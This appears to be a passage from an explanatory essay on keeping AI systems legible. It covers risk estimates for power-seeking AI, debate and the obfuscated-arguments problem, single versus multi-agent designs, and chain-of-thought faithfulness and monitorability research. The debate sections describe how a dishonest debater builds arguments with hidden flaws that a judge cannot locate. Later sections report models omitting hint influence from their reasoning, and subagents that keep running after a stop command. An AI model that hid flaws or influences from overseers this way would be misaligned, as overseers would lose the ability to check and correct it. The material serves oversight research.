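To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start by multiplying the probabilities of four propositions from a 2021 analysis by Joseph Carlsmith. Each probability is conditional on the earlier propositions and on the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith's figures give about a 10% chance that people permanently lose control to AI, with catastrophic results.

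Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". Their larger estimate cuts the first and third by 90% and the second by 50%. Their smaller estimate cuts the first and third by 50% and the second by 25%.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger revision | Smaller revision | Third factor only, cut tenfold | Third factor only, halved |
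|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI without that safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2. Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4. That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
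| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** | **about 1%** | **about 5%** |

The last two columns are an added calculation, not Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own. The calculation changes only the third factor, which depends on detecting and disabling dangerous agents. On this split, legibility alone lowers the risk from 10% to about 1% or 5%, depending on how much it helps. The rest of the fall, to 0.05% or 1.9%, comes from the claim that language agents are easier to instruct. In the larger revision, detection lowers the risk about tenfold and easier instruction lowers it a further twentyfold, for a total reduction of about two-hundredfold.

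The split between the factors is rough. Readable plans might also lower the first factor by helping developers build safer agents, and the revised third factor also reflects how likely Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think developers are to use language agents at all. They find it hard to assign precise probabilities and offer the numbers for concreteness. Still, to cut the third factor tenfold, the plans must be accurate, someone must read them in time, and that person must be able to disable the agent. These are premises 2, 3 and 4 of the argument from legibility.

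Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also state several assumptions:

- The language model is not told that its outputs drive an agent, and it knows nothing about how the rest of the agent works. It therefore has no incentive to mislead anyone.
- The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs. To pursue a long-term plan of its own, it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.
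- The model specifies each action in natural language, as part of a larger plan that people or another model can evaluate.
- Prompts do not push the model towards a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes justified an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4.
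- Developers will choose language agents because they are more capable, easier to use and easier to explain than the alternatives.

They acknowledge that agents trained by trial and error may do better at tasks that require practice, which would draw investment away from language agents. Sceptics question whether the other assumptions still hold.

An agent like Sam Moore has one model and one memory, so a monolithic agent that kept its plans in a text file would have the same advantages. The argument therefore supports written plans, but it supports dividing a system only to the extent that division forces the system to write down things a single agent would leave unwritten, such as the winter searcher's findings.

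### When every step looks sound

The same researchers who hoped to supervise AI through small steps also found a serious difficulty with it while working on *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question too hard for a human judge, breaking the dispute into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described trials in which people played both debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This became known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

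For example, a dishonest debater might claim that 8,633 is a prime number. It is actually 89 × 97, and a standard test can show that it isn't prime without revealing those factors. The debater can still defend the claim step by step. If 8,633 had any factors besides 1 and itself, at least one would lie between 2 and 92, so the debater makes 91 small claims, that 2 does not divide 8,633, that 3 does not, and so on up to 92. If all 91 were true, 8,633 would be prime, but the claim about 89 is false. A judge who checks ten claims at random has only an 11% chance of finding the false one.

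With a number this small, the judge could check all 91. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can factor in practice. Both debaters know from a quick test that the dishonest argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a tiny chance of being wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's long, correct proof that the test works. Any step the judge picks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

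Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by debates on physics questions, such as one about icebergs, where they could not find any feature that set the dishonest arguments apart. A debater can construct such arguments by a fairly general method. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues from that subclaim to the answer, then keeps defending each subclaim in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

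Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One honest argument in the experiments had about thirty steps when less than half of it was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of thirty steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 74%. Experts often know an answer through intuitions built from many cases, and may need a different, much longer argument to convince someone who lacks them. A written argument can therefore be honest and correct without recording how anyone reached the conclusion.

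Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. This weakens premise 2, because each message can be readable without the whole being readable. The council's report might rest on sixty findings that each seem plausible to an official who reads them, even though one is wrong in a way that reverses the recommendation.

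### Prover-estimator debate

Five years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. When the debate reaches the last subclaim, a human judge decides whether it is true. The prover's reward is proportional to the error in the estimate, and becomes a penalty if the prover got the direction of the error wrong. During the debate, the estimator is also penalised for contradicting its earlier estimates.

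The prime-number example shows why this helps. Suppose that neither side can do the divisions, and treat the 91 steps as a single round. The estimator is confident that exactly one step is false but has no idea which, so it gives each step a probability of 90/91. If the prover picks a step and calls the estimate too low, it gains 1/91 if the step is true and loses 90/91 if the step is false. Its expected gain is

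(90/91) × (1/91) − (1/91) × (90/91) = 0

The prover can gain from dishonesty only if it can locate the flaw in its argument better than the estimator can, and it can't do that when the argument is obfuscated.

The same arithmetic shows the cost. Suppose the number really were prime, so that all 91 steps were true. A dishonest estimator could still insist that exactly one was false and give each a probability of 90/91. An honest prover would then gain just 1/91 for showing that a step was true, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, which means that small errors about the subclaims cannot make a large difference to the main claim. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the main verdict must change with probability at most

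*ρ* × *ε*

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. In the prime-number argument, *ρ* is 91, because a 1/91 chance of error in each step is enough to overturn the verdict with certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of fragility with a review of drug trials. If two-thirds of the studies favour a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which makes *ρ* equal to 4. The difference matters for training, because the number of debates needed before the system receives a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates if *ρ* is 4, but about 750,000 if *ρ* is 91.

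Besides stability, the guarantee requires an honest prover that can answer every subclaim it raises. Each round can have only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. Going from five to ten multiplies that bound by about 65,000. The prover and estimator also need similar knowledge, since a much stronger prover might hide things from the estimator. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is about average rewards and doesn't ensure a correct verdict in every debate. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem, which came from how that version defined stability.

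The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. It therefore does not reward false or obfuscated arguments, but it is less useful because it also rejects honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plainer account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support it. They leave open how often this happens. In a reply, Beth Barnes praised the theory but said that it does not solve the examples in her original post. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

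There is little evidence yet on how the method works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve from around 60%, the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. But their models were weak, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, so the result is limited evidence about what stronger models could do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a new protocol with theoretical guarantees that hold in the worst case, not just on average.

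The distinction between stable and fragile arguments is useful to the council even without a formal debate. An estimate of bus prices drawn from a dozen independent price lists will still be roughly right if one list contains a mistake. A conclusion that the buses can run the current timetable may fail if the battery range, the chargers or the grid connection falls short, so an official with limited time should check those steps first. The claim that matters most for subagent risk, that everything the assistant started has stopped, is also fragile, because it is false if even one process is still running. Each process is easy to check, but only if the official has a complete list of what the assistant started.

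## The sceptics' case: general components and pressure to integrate

Controls at boundaries and checks on small steps are useful only while systems have boundaries and steps that people can follow. Sceptics doubt that the most capable systems will keep them. They expect the difficult thinking to happen in one component, which would then be as hard to trust as a monolithic agent. They also expect that dividing work in ways people can follow will reduce performance, so developers who stop doing it will outcompete those who don't. Dividing a task would still create hand-offs (premise 1 of the argument from legibility), but these would either cover only the easy parts of the work or disappear as developers gave up the division.

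### Where the difficult thinking happens

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, sees Drexler's plan to split AI into services as an attempt to dodge the alignment problem rather than solve it. That problem is how to get a capable AI system to pursue what its designers intend. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares expects that developers will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or put so much general intelligence into one service that it raises the whole alignment problem again.

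A harder question than the bus one shows this better. Suppose the council wanted a battery that kept its full range at −20 °C, and nobody knew how to make one. Searchers could collect papers and a checker could compare claims with them, but some component would have to come up with the design. An official could read the finished design at the hand-off without learning how the component arrived at it or what else it had considered.

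The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had already described a similar dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He was especially concerned about the overseer that combines them. To assemble services for unfamiliar tasks, it needs a broad understanding of the world, and it has to work over long periods to carry out and monitor its plans. In the council's assistant, the planner has this job. Even if every searcher is narrow and stops after twenty minutes, the planner decides what they look for and what to make of the results. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too. The disagreement would then be about whether an overseer built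 that way could compete.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, questioned whether hard problems can be divided at all in a 2022 post that he called a rant on problem factorization. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But he argues that nobody can divide problems in general, and that a safety method based on division has to work on the subproblems of every subproblem, so a single piece that people can't divide could spoil the whole plan. Critics replied that companies achieve things no individual could, largely because different people work on different parts. That is good evidence that adding people often helps, but it doesn't show that every important problem can be divided.

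Drexler's best reply to Soares is that he never assumed the components would be weak. He can accept that one or all of the components will be generally intelligent and still deny that they will act together as a single agent.

Under this reply, developers must still make each capable component trustworthy enough for its role, so division does not replace alignment. The argument from legibility can still hold, because it claims only that a divided system is easier to stop than a monolithic agent of equal ability. Ngo himself thought that a superintelligent system of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually.

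### What readable division costs

Ngo accepts that an advanced AI system may have modules, as the human brain has lobes, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate. His reason is that people don't know which structures work best, so a system that learns its own will usually outperform one that has to use theirs. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on wide background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He added that if many services need the same abilities, merging them would be more efficient.

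Human checks also take time. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report and considered a search for a cancer cure in which people had to approve each subtask. McCluskey thought the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with an agent working alone. He hadn't found a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use such an agent, but he thought the cancer example was "close enough to be unsettling". High-speed share trading may be a better example, because programs already trade faster than anyone can supervise them.

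Hanson also quotes Rohin Shah, who expected services to arrive first because structured designs need less computing power. But he expected a monolithic agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one, because end-to-end training had already beaten structured designs elsewhere.

Hanson's answer comes from the economics of firms. Most scholars now doubt that unregulated firms would grow as large as Marx and Engels predicted, with one dominating each industry. A firm tends to do work itself if the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Otherwise, it usually does better to buy from someone else. Hanson thinks similar considerations will limit how much AI developers merge. He calls it a vast exaggeration to infer from today's machine learning that much larger systems will have little internal structure.

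If Hanson is right, work will stay divided among components where someone can specify a piece of it in advance. The council's planner could write a good "contract" for finding the prices of five named bus models. It would struggle to write one for deciding whether a lower price is worth a shorter winter range, which is probably the decision an official would most like to inspect, because the answer depends on everything else in the report.

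Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the same objection about language models in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. Habryka said that AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of no fair test in which giving a subproblem to a separate process beat writing a good prompt. He expected developers to build agents mainly through end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for its results, and he thought these agents would be hard to audit and align. Another participant cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample. Its designers had tested it with parts of the surrounding program removed and found that those parts mattered.

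Christiano replied by predicting a growing gap between what a model could do in an immediate answer and what it could do with written reasoning, tools and decomposition. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a problem into parts, each handled with only some of the information, would obviously help about as much as written reasoning does. He thought that end-to-end training would add little to performance, and that even models trained that way would keep breaking tasks into pieces that people could at least superficially understand.

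### One general model in several roles

The sceptics were right that the components would be general. Graham Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* describes CodeR, which fixes software faults with five agents: a manager that writes the plan, an agent that reproduces the fault, another that locates it, an editor and a verifier. All five run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions and tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes subagents similarly. Each has its own instructions, tools, permissions and *context window*, the text a model can take into account at once.

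Developers do sometimes choose different models for different roles. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that Claude Code's subagent for exploring code switched to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Walden Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, got real gains on difficult problems by letting Claude and GPT models consult each other. Some were better at debugging, others at interpreting images or writing tests. But these are general models with different strengths, unlike a chemistry service with no knowledge of finance.

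Each silo in Soares's dilemma therefore now has broad abilities. Its boundaries are instructions, withheld information and restricted tools, all of which a developer can change in minutes. Restricting tools still works on a model with broad knowledge, but the restriction lasts only as long as developers have a reason to keep it.

### Models that know they are agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model inside a language agent would not know it was driving one. Critics replied at the time that a capable model could work this out. For example, if a prompt lists three failed approaches to a problem, and they are the three the model would have tried first, the model could reasonably infer that a program had been running copies of it in a loop.

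The critics also doubted that a model would have to store a secret plan in the agent's readable memory. A model that forms a plan in one set of circumstances can form the same plan again in similar ones, without writing anything down.

Developers now often tell models their roles outright. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that the prompts in Anthropic's research system assign roles and specify how many subagents the lead agent should start. According to Yan, models have come to understand tools, the limits of their own context, and how to condense what they know for collaborators. But they can still be wrong about their situation. At Cognition, agents wrongly assumed that the agents they had started had the same information.

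So the 2023 assumption no longer holds for systems like these. This removes one reason to trust the models' written plans, though it does not show that the models mislead anyone. If a searcher has information that a checker will read its findings, it could, in principle, write them to satisfy the checker.

### Agents trained to work together

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, forecast in August 2025 that hand-written roles for agents would not last. It expected multi-agent systems to spread, because agents working in parallel save time and can usefully process more text than one model can. But it expected developers to train models to coordinate instead of telling them how. The models would then choose how many subagents to start, what kind to use, how to divide the task and how to settle conflicts. Epoch AI compared fixed roles to telling a model to think step by step,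 a trick that better training made unnecessary. It said it would not be surprised by major announcements of such training within a year or two.

Cognition's experience partly supports this. Devin can now act as a manager that splits a large job, starts other Devins and coordinates their work. Managers trained on small delegated tasks gave overly detailed instructions, even when they had little information about the code. Subagents did not report discoveries that other subagents needed, because no training environment had required them to. Cognition is still working on these faults one by one. It also tried having a small, fast model consult a larger one when it got stuck, but the small model was poor at choosing when and what to ask. Yan considers this a training problem and says that Cognition will train future models with such exchanges in mind.

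Epoch AI's forecast supports only part of the sceptics' case, because if it is right, there will be more hand-offs. But models would decide where the hand-offs occur, and training would favour whatever exchanges improved the final result, whether or not people could follow them. Functional transparency would suffer even if every message stayed in plain English. A diagram can now show an official that the winter searcher's job is to find out about batteries. A planner trained to divide tasks for itself might split the question by bus model on Monday and by supplier on Tuesday, and the official would have to use that day's trace to work out what each component was for.

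### The advice to remove subagents

In October 2026, Anthropic advised business customers to consider using fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, until the system resembled the company's organisation chart. In comparisons across several businesses, a single agent often produced better work than either a team of subagents or one agent with a huge prompt, and often did so faster and at lower cost. The single agent sees short descriptions of its tools and *skills*, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, and loads the full version of one only when needed.

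Anthropic gives three reasons for the result. An agent that has seen every earlier step can connect the findings, whereas a coordinator working from summaries may miss the connections. Teams had split the work mainly to keep each prompt short, and loading skills on demand removes that reason. The models have also improved. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. In many of the designs that Anthropic reviewed, the model no longer needed most of the structure. Habryka had expected something similar in 2023.

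Neubig had made a similar case when GPT-4o was among the leading models, drawing on his work on OpenHands, a framework for software agents. He argued that a fixed structure fails when a task doesn't fit it. CodeR's verifier, for example, can't search for a file because only another agent has the search tools. Information also disappears when an agent passes on a summary instead of everything it found. He proposed giving one general model all the tools and, at least for the time being, all the instructions.

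These are engineers' accounts of their own products, and Anthropic doesn't name the customers. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary, notes that the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. But the summary adds that Vals AI, an independent model tester, found in early October that teams of agents barely improved results and cost much more. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that in the company's own tests, multi-agent versions typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models process) as single agents on equivalent tasks.

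KIberblick describes a failure that matters for legibility. A customer-support agent became faster after it absorbed its specialists, but it answered a question about a delivery date instead of looking the date up as the shipping specialist would have. In a divided system, an official could have noticed that no message had gone to the shipping specialist. With a single agent, the official would have to know that a lookup should have happened and then search the trace for it.

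Anthropic still recommends subagents for checking work, for giving different parts of a system different permissions, and for parallel tasks whose context the system can discard afterwards. It also recommends them when too much context measurably harms a single agent's work, or when the agent has trouble choosing tools. Neubig likewise makes an exception for agents that hold privileged information or act for different people.

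Yan reached a similar position from the opposite direction. In 2025 he told developers not to build multi-agent systems, because agents working in parallel make small decisions that conflict. Ten months later, he reported that some designs worked, mostly those in which several agents contribute ideas but only one changes the code. A separate reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context, partly because it has to question decisions that the coding agent took for granted. This is a clear example of what Christiano had in mind, where hiding information from a component improves the result, but it doesn't show that the gain is as large as the gain from written reasoning.

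### When organised teams do better

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, December 2026) seems at first to contradict the advice to remove subagents. The study tested ways of organising agents on 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Organisation | Share solved | Problems solved, out of 23 |
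|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| A team of four | 57% | 13 |
| A phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

Systems often settle on one line of reasoning and stay there. The phased organisation addresses this by exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer. The improvement is large, but there are so few problems that each one counts for more than four percentage points. The figures also compare only different ways of organising several agents, whereas premise 5 requires a comparison with a single agent that can spend as much effort as the whole team.

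The study also fits Anthropic's advice better than it first appears to. Mathematical proofs benefit from trying different ideas and having someone check them with fresh eyes, which are among the uses Anthropic reserves subagents for, while a conversation with a customer benefits from continuity. In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement worked better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

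Other comparisons are mixed too. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across four benchmarks, the average differences they highlight range from a gain of 8.7% to a loss of 4.6%. Adding agents can also reduce accuracy. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent receives a fragment of a flag, so a larger group has more information in total. Accuracy rose up to about 16 agents and then fell.

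The evidence suggests that developers will continue to divide a system into components only where this improves the work or saves time or money, and will reconsider the division whenever the models improve. It does not support the prediction that competition will remove division altogether.

### What remains of the council's assistant

The reasons that Anthropic and Yan give for keeping subagents suggest what a developer might do with the council's assistant in late 2026.

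| Component | Reason to keep it separate | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | None, since it needs to see every result | Becomes the main agent |
| Three searchers | They work in parallel, and nobody needs most of what they read | Remain if the searches are long |
| Checker | It judges claims better without knowing how the searchers found them | Remains |
| Writer | None, since it needs everything the planner knows | Becomes part of the main agent |

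This version has eight hand-offs instead of ten, so an official loses little by that measure. But the main agent, a modest version of Ngo's overseer, now decides how much weight to give the winter range, compares it with the price and writes the recommendation without passing anything to another component. The searches remain easy to inspect, but the judgement that determines the answer happens inside that one component.

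The change also has advantages for subagent risk. The stop command has one fewer subagent to reach, and the remaining searchers could be like most of the subagents Yan sees in use, which read but don't change anything. If one of these keeps running after a stop command, it wastes some computing power but doesn't answer suppliers. However, merging tools along with tasks is dangerous. If a developer follows Neubig's advice and gives the main agent every tool, the same process may have access to both the search engine and the council's purchasing account.

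Anyone whose argument assumes that systems will stay divided into components therefore needs to give a reason why they would. Where division also improves the work, as with an independent checker, the council gets the extra legibility at no additional cost. Elsewhere, somebody has to pay for division or require it. The council could write into its contract that purchasing must run as a separate component with its own permissions. It could also require a single agent to save its findings on range, cost and charging before it makes a recommendation, which would recover some of what the hand-offs provided. Some of Drexler's monitoring could also work for a single agent, since software can track which skills and tools the agent loads much as it would track which services a component calls.

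How much delay a buyer will accept from a divided assistant depends on the job. If it takes ten minutes and a single agent takes five, a council choosing buses for the next fifteen years can easily wait, but a company with a customer on the phone has much less reason to.

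## Whether the messages show what the components are doing

An official can read everything passed at the council assistant's eight remaining hand-offs. But a modern single agent also writes a great deal. A *reasoning model*, which developers have trained to work through a problem in text before answering, may write several pages about range, price and charging before it recommends anything. Premises 2 and 5 of the argument from legibility therefore hold only if dividing the work makes the written record a better guide to what the system is doing than one agent's chain of thought would be.

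### What separate contexts add

The most direct test comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which compared three ways of getting a language model to reason before it answered a multiple-choice question. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that did not include the original question. For example, if the original question was whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order, one context received only the question of when The Shins formed, and another received only the question of when Paramore formed. In a final step, the model received the original question and both dates.

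Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning and compare it with the text, so the researchers used indirect tests. In some, they cut the written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy fell and the written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, the text left out something that shaped the answer.

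| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts did best on both signs of faithfulness. A score for how much the answer depended on having the full reasoning roughly doubled, from 10.8 to 20.5, but accuracy fell by about four points. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so separate contexts kept only a third of the accuracy gain from a chain of thought.

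The middle column shows that writing subquestions in one context made the model more susceptible to the wrong suggestion, so the protection came from keeping the suggestion away from steps that didn't need it, not from the question-and-answer format. Suppose an official tells the council's assistant, "We think electric buses will pay for themselves." A single agent has that sentence in its context at every step. In the divided assistant, the main agent receives it, but the winter searcher doesn't have to. The suggestion can still influence how the main agent weighs the findings, which may be why accuracy fell by nine points even with separate contexts.

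The result for inserted mistakes also points to a drawback, since a system that relies on its written intermediate answers will rely on them even when they are wrong. An incorrect range from the winter searcher would probably do more damage in the divided assistant than the same mistake in a single agent's notes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model from the generation of Claude 1.3 and 1,200 fairly short questions. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original. Another kind of bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", hardly affected any of the three methods. The researchers thought training might reduce the loss of accuracy. There seems to be no direct replication with later reasoning models, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The mechanism is more likely to still hold than the numbers, because a component can't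 be swayed by a sentence it never received. In a recent example, Cognition's code reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context.

### How written reasoning misleads without intent

A model's text can give a false picture of its computation without any intent to deceive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The model has corrected the error internally, but the text doesn't show the correction. The same paper reports that biases in a prompt that the model's text doesn't mention, like those Turpin and colleagues tested, can cut accuracy by up to 36%.

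These gaps are less surprising given how developers train reasoning models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the written reasoning only to the extent that it contributes to that answer. Such training does not penalize a model for leaving out a step if the answer is right, or for continuing to write after settling on an answer, which some models appear to do.

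Researchers often measure the problem by giving a model a question with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or what looks like a leaked answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, with rates of acknowledgement as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, Young searched its reasoning and its final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

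| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning looks much more open here than in the Anthropic study, but the two used different measures. Young's search words included "source" and "pattern", which a model might use without admitting anything. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, reported overall faithfulness of 69.7% under one scoring method and 82.6% under another. There are also published warnings that tests with hints can overstate the problem. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The difference between reasoning and answers is still too large and one-sided to dismiss, although it varied from 19.6% of cases for one model to 94.7% for another.

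### Text that is good enough to monitor

An overseer may not need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, an OpenAI post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. Its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Guan, Wang and colleagues prefer to measure *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can use an agent's reasoning to predict something about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

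*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The first changes the input, for instance by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can find evidence of the change's influence. The second checks whether the text shows a valid route to a correct answer. The third looks for a property of the behaviour itself, such as cheating on a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly.

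Scoring the tests with changed inputs takes some care, because a model that follows a hint might have succeeded anyway. Let *p*₀ be the model's success rate without the hint and *p*₁ its success rate with it. The smallest share of successes that must be due to the hint is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint by *R*, and caps the result at 1. If a hint raises success from 20% to 80%, *R* is 0.75. A monitor that attributes 60% of the successes to the hint then scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

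Scores like this can mislead when the hint has little effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, monitorability appeared to drop late in training, which Guan and colleagues later traced to noise. The model had largely stopped giving deliberately poor answers in response to the prompt, so a monitor had little to detect.

The amount of text is also an imperfect guide to how easily a system can be monitored. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning is generally more revealing, but the second model was about as easy to monitor despite writing less reasoning on every test. The comparison couldn't cover misbehaviour, because the model didn't misbehave on the one public test for it.

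For the council, these results support a modest version of premise 2. Written reasoning often reveals that something has influenced a model, and software can look for signs of this, but finding none is weaker evidence that there was no influence. This applies equally to a single agent's chain of thought and a searcher's, so it is not yet a reason to divide a system into components.

### Do small tasks leave less in writing?

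Text is most revealing when a model can't do the task without it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models, each word passes through a fixed number of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a later result can reach an earlier layer again only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn to use it much as people use language. They distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so, which can still expose misbehaviour but is easier to lose.

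Factored cognition, which splits a problem into small pieces, seems to make messages less revealing, because a model may be able to do an easy piece without writing any reasoning. For example, a component that only has to find the range of one bus on one page can copy the number.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests how question difficulty changes a model's use of its own written reasoning. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On the school problems, the model usually ignored the altered step and continued with its original, correct reasoning.

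The kind of alteration might explain part of that difference, because only the school problems had their numbers or operations changed. So Jia and Mu also made numerical changes to harder arithmetic problems, and errors carried through in 64.5% of cases. Difficulty, measured by how well the model does on that kind of task, mattered far more than the kind of alteration. The pattern held for a Llama model of similar size. A small model with reasoning training passed on fewer errors overall, so the effect may be weaker in frontier systems.

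A monitor can often work out a step that the model skipped, such as 2 × 2 = 4, so Jia and Mu's conclusion that the trace carries no signal for a monitor on easy tasks is too strong. Their test also measures whether the text controls the answer, which is different from whether it describes what the model computed.

Dividing a task into small subtasks probably leaves less written reasoning inside each component and more usable results in the messages between them, though no experiment seems to have tested the combination directly. The winter searcher, for example, may write no reasoning about a range it copied, but an official loses little by not knowing how it copied a number. The searcher can send the range to the main agent only as a message. This fits the 2023 experiment, where final answers depended more heavily on written results from separate contexts.

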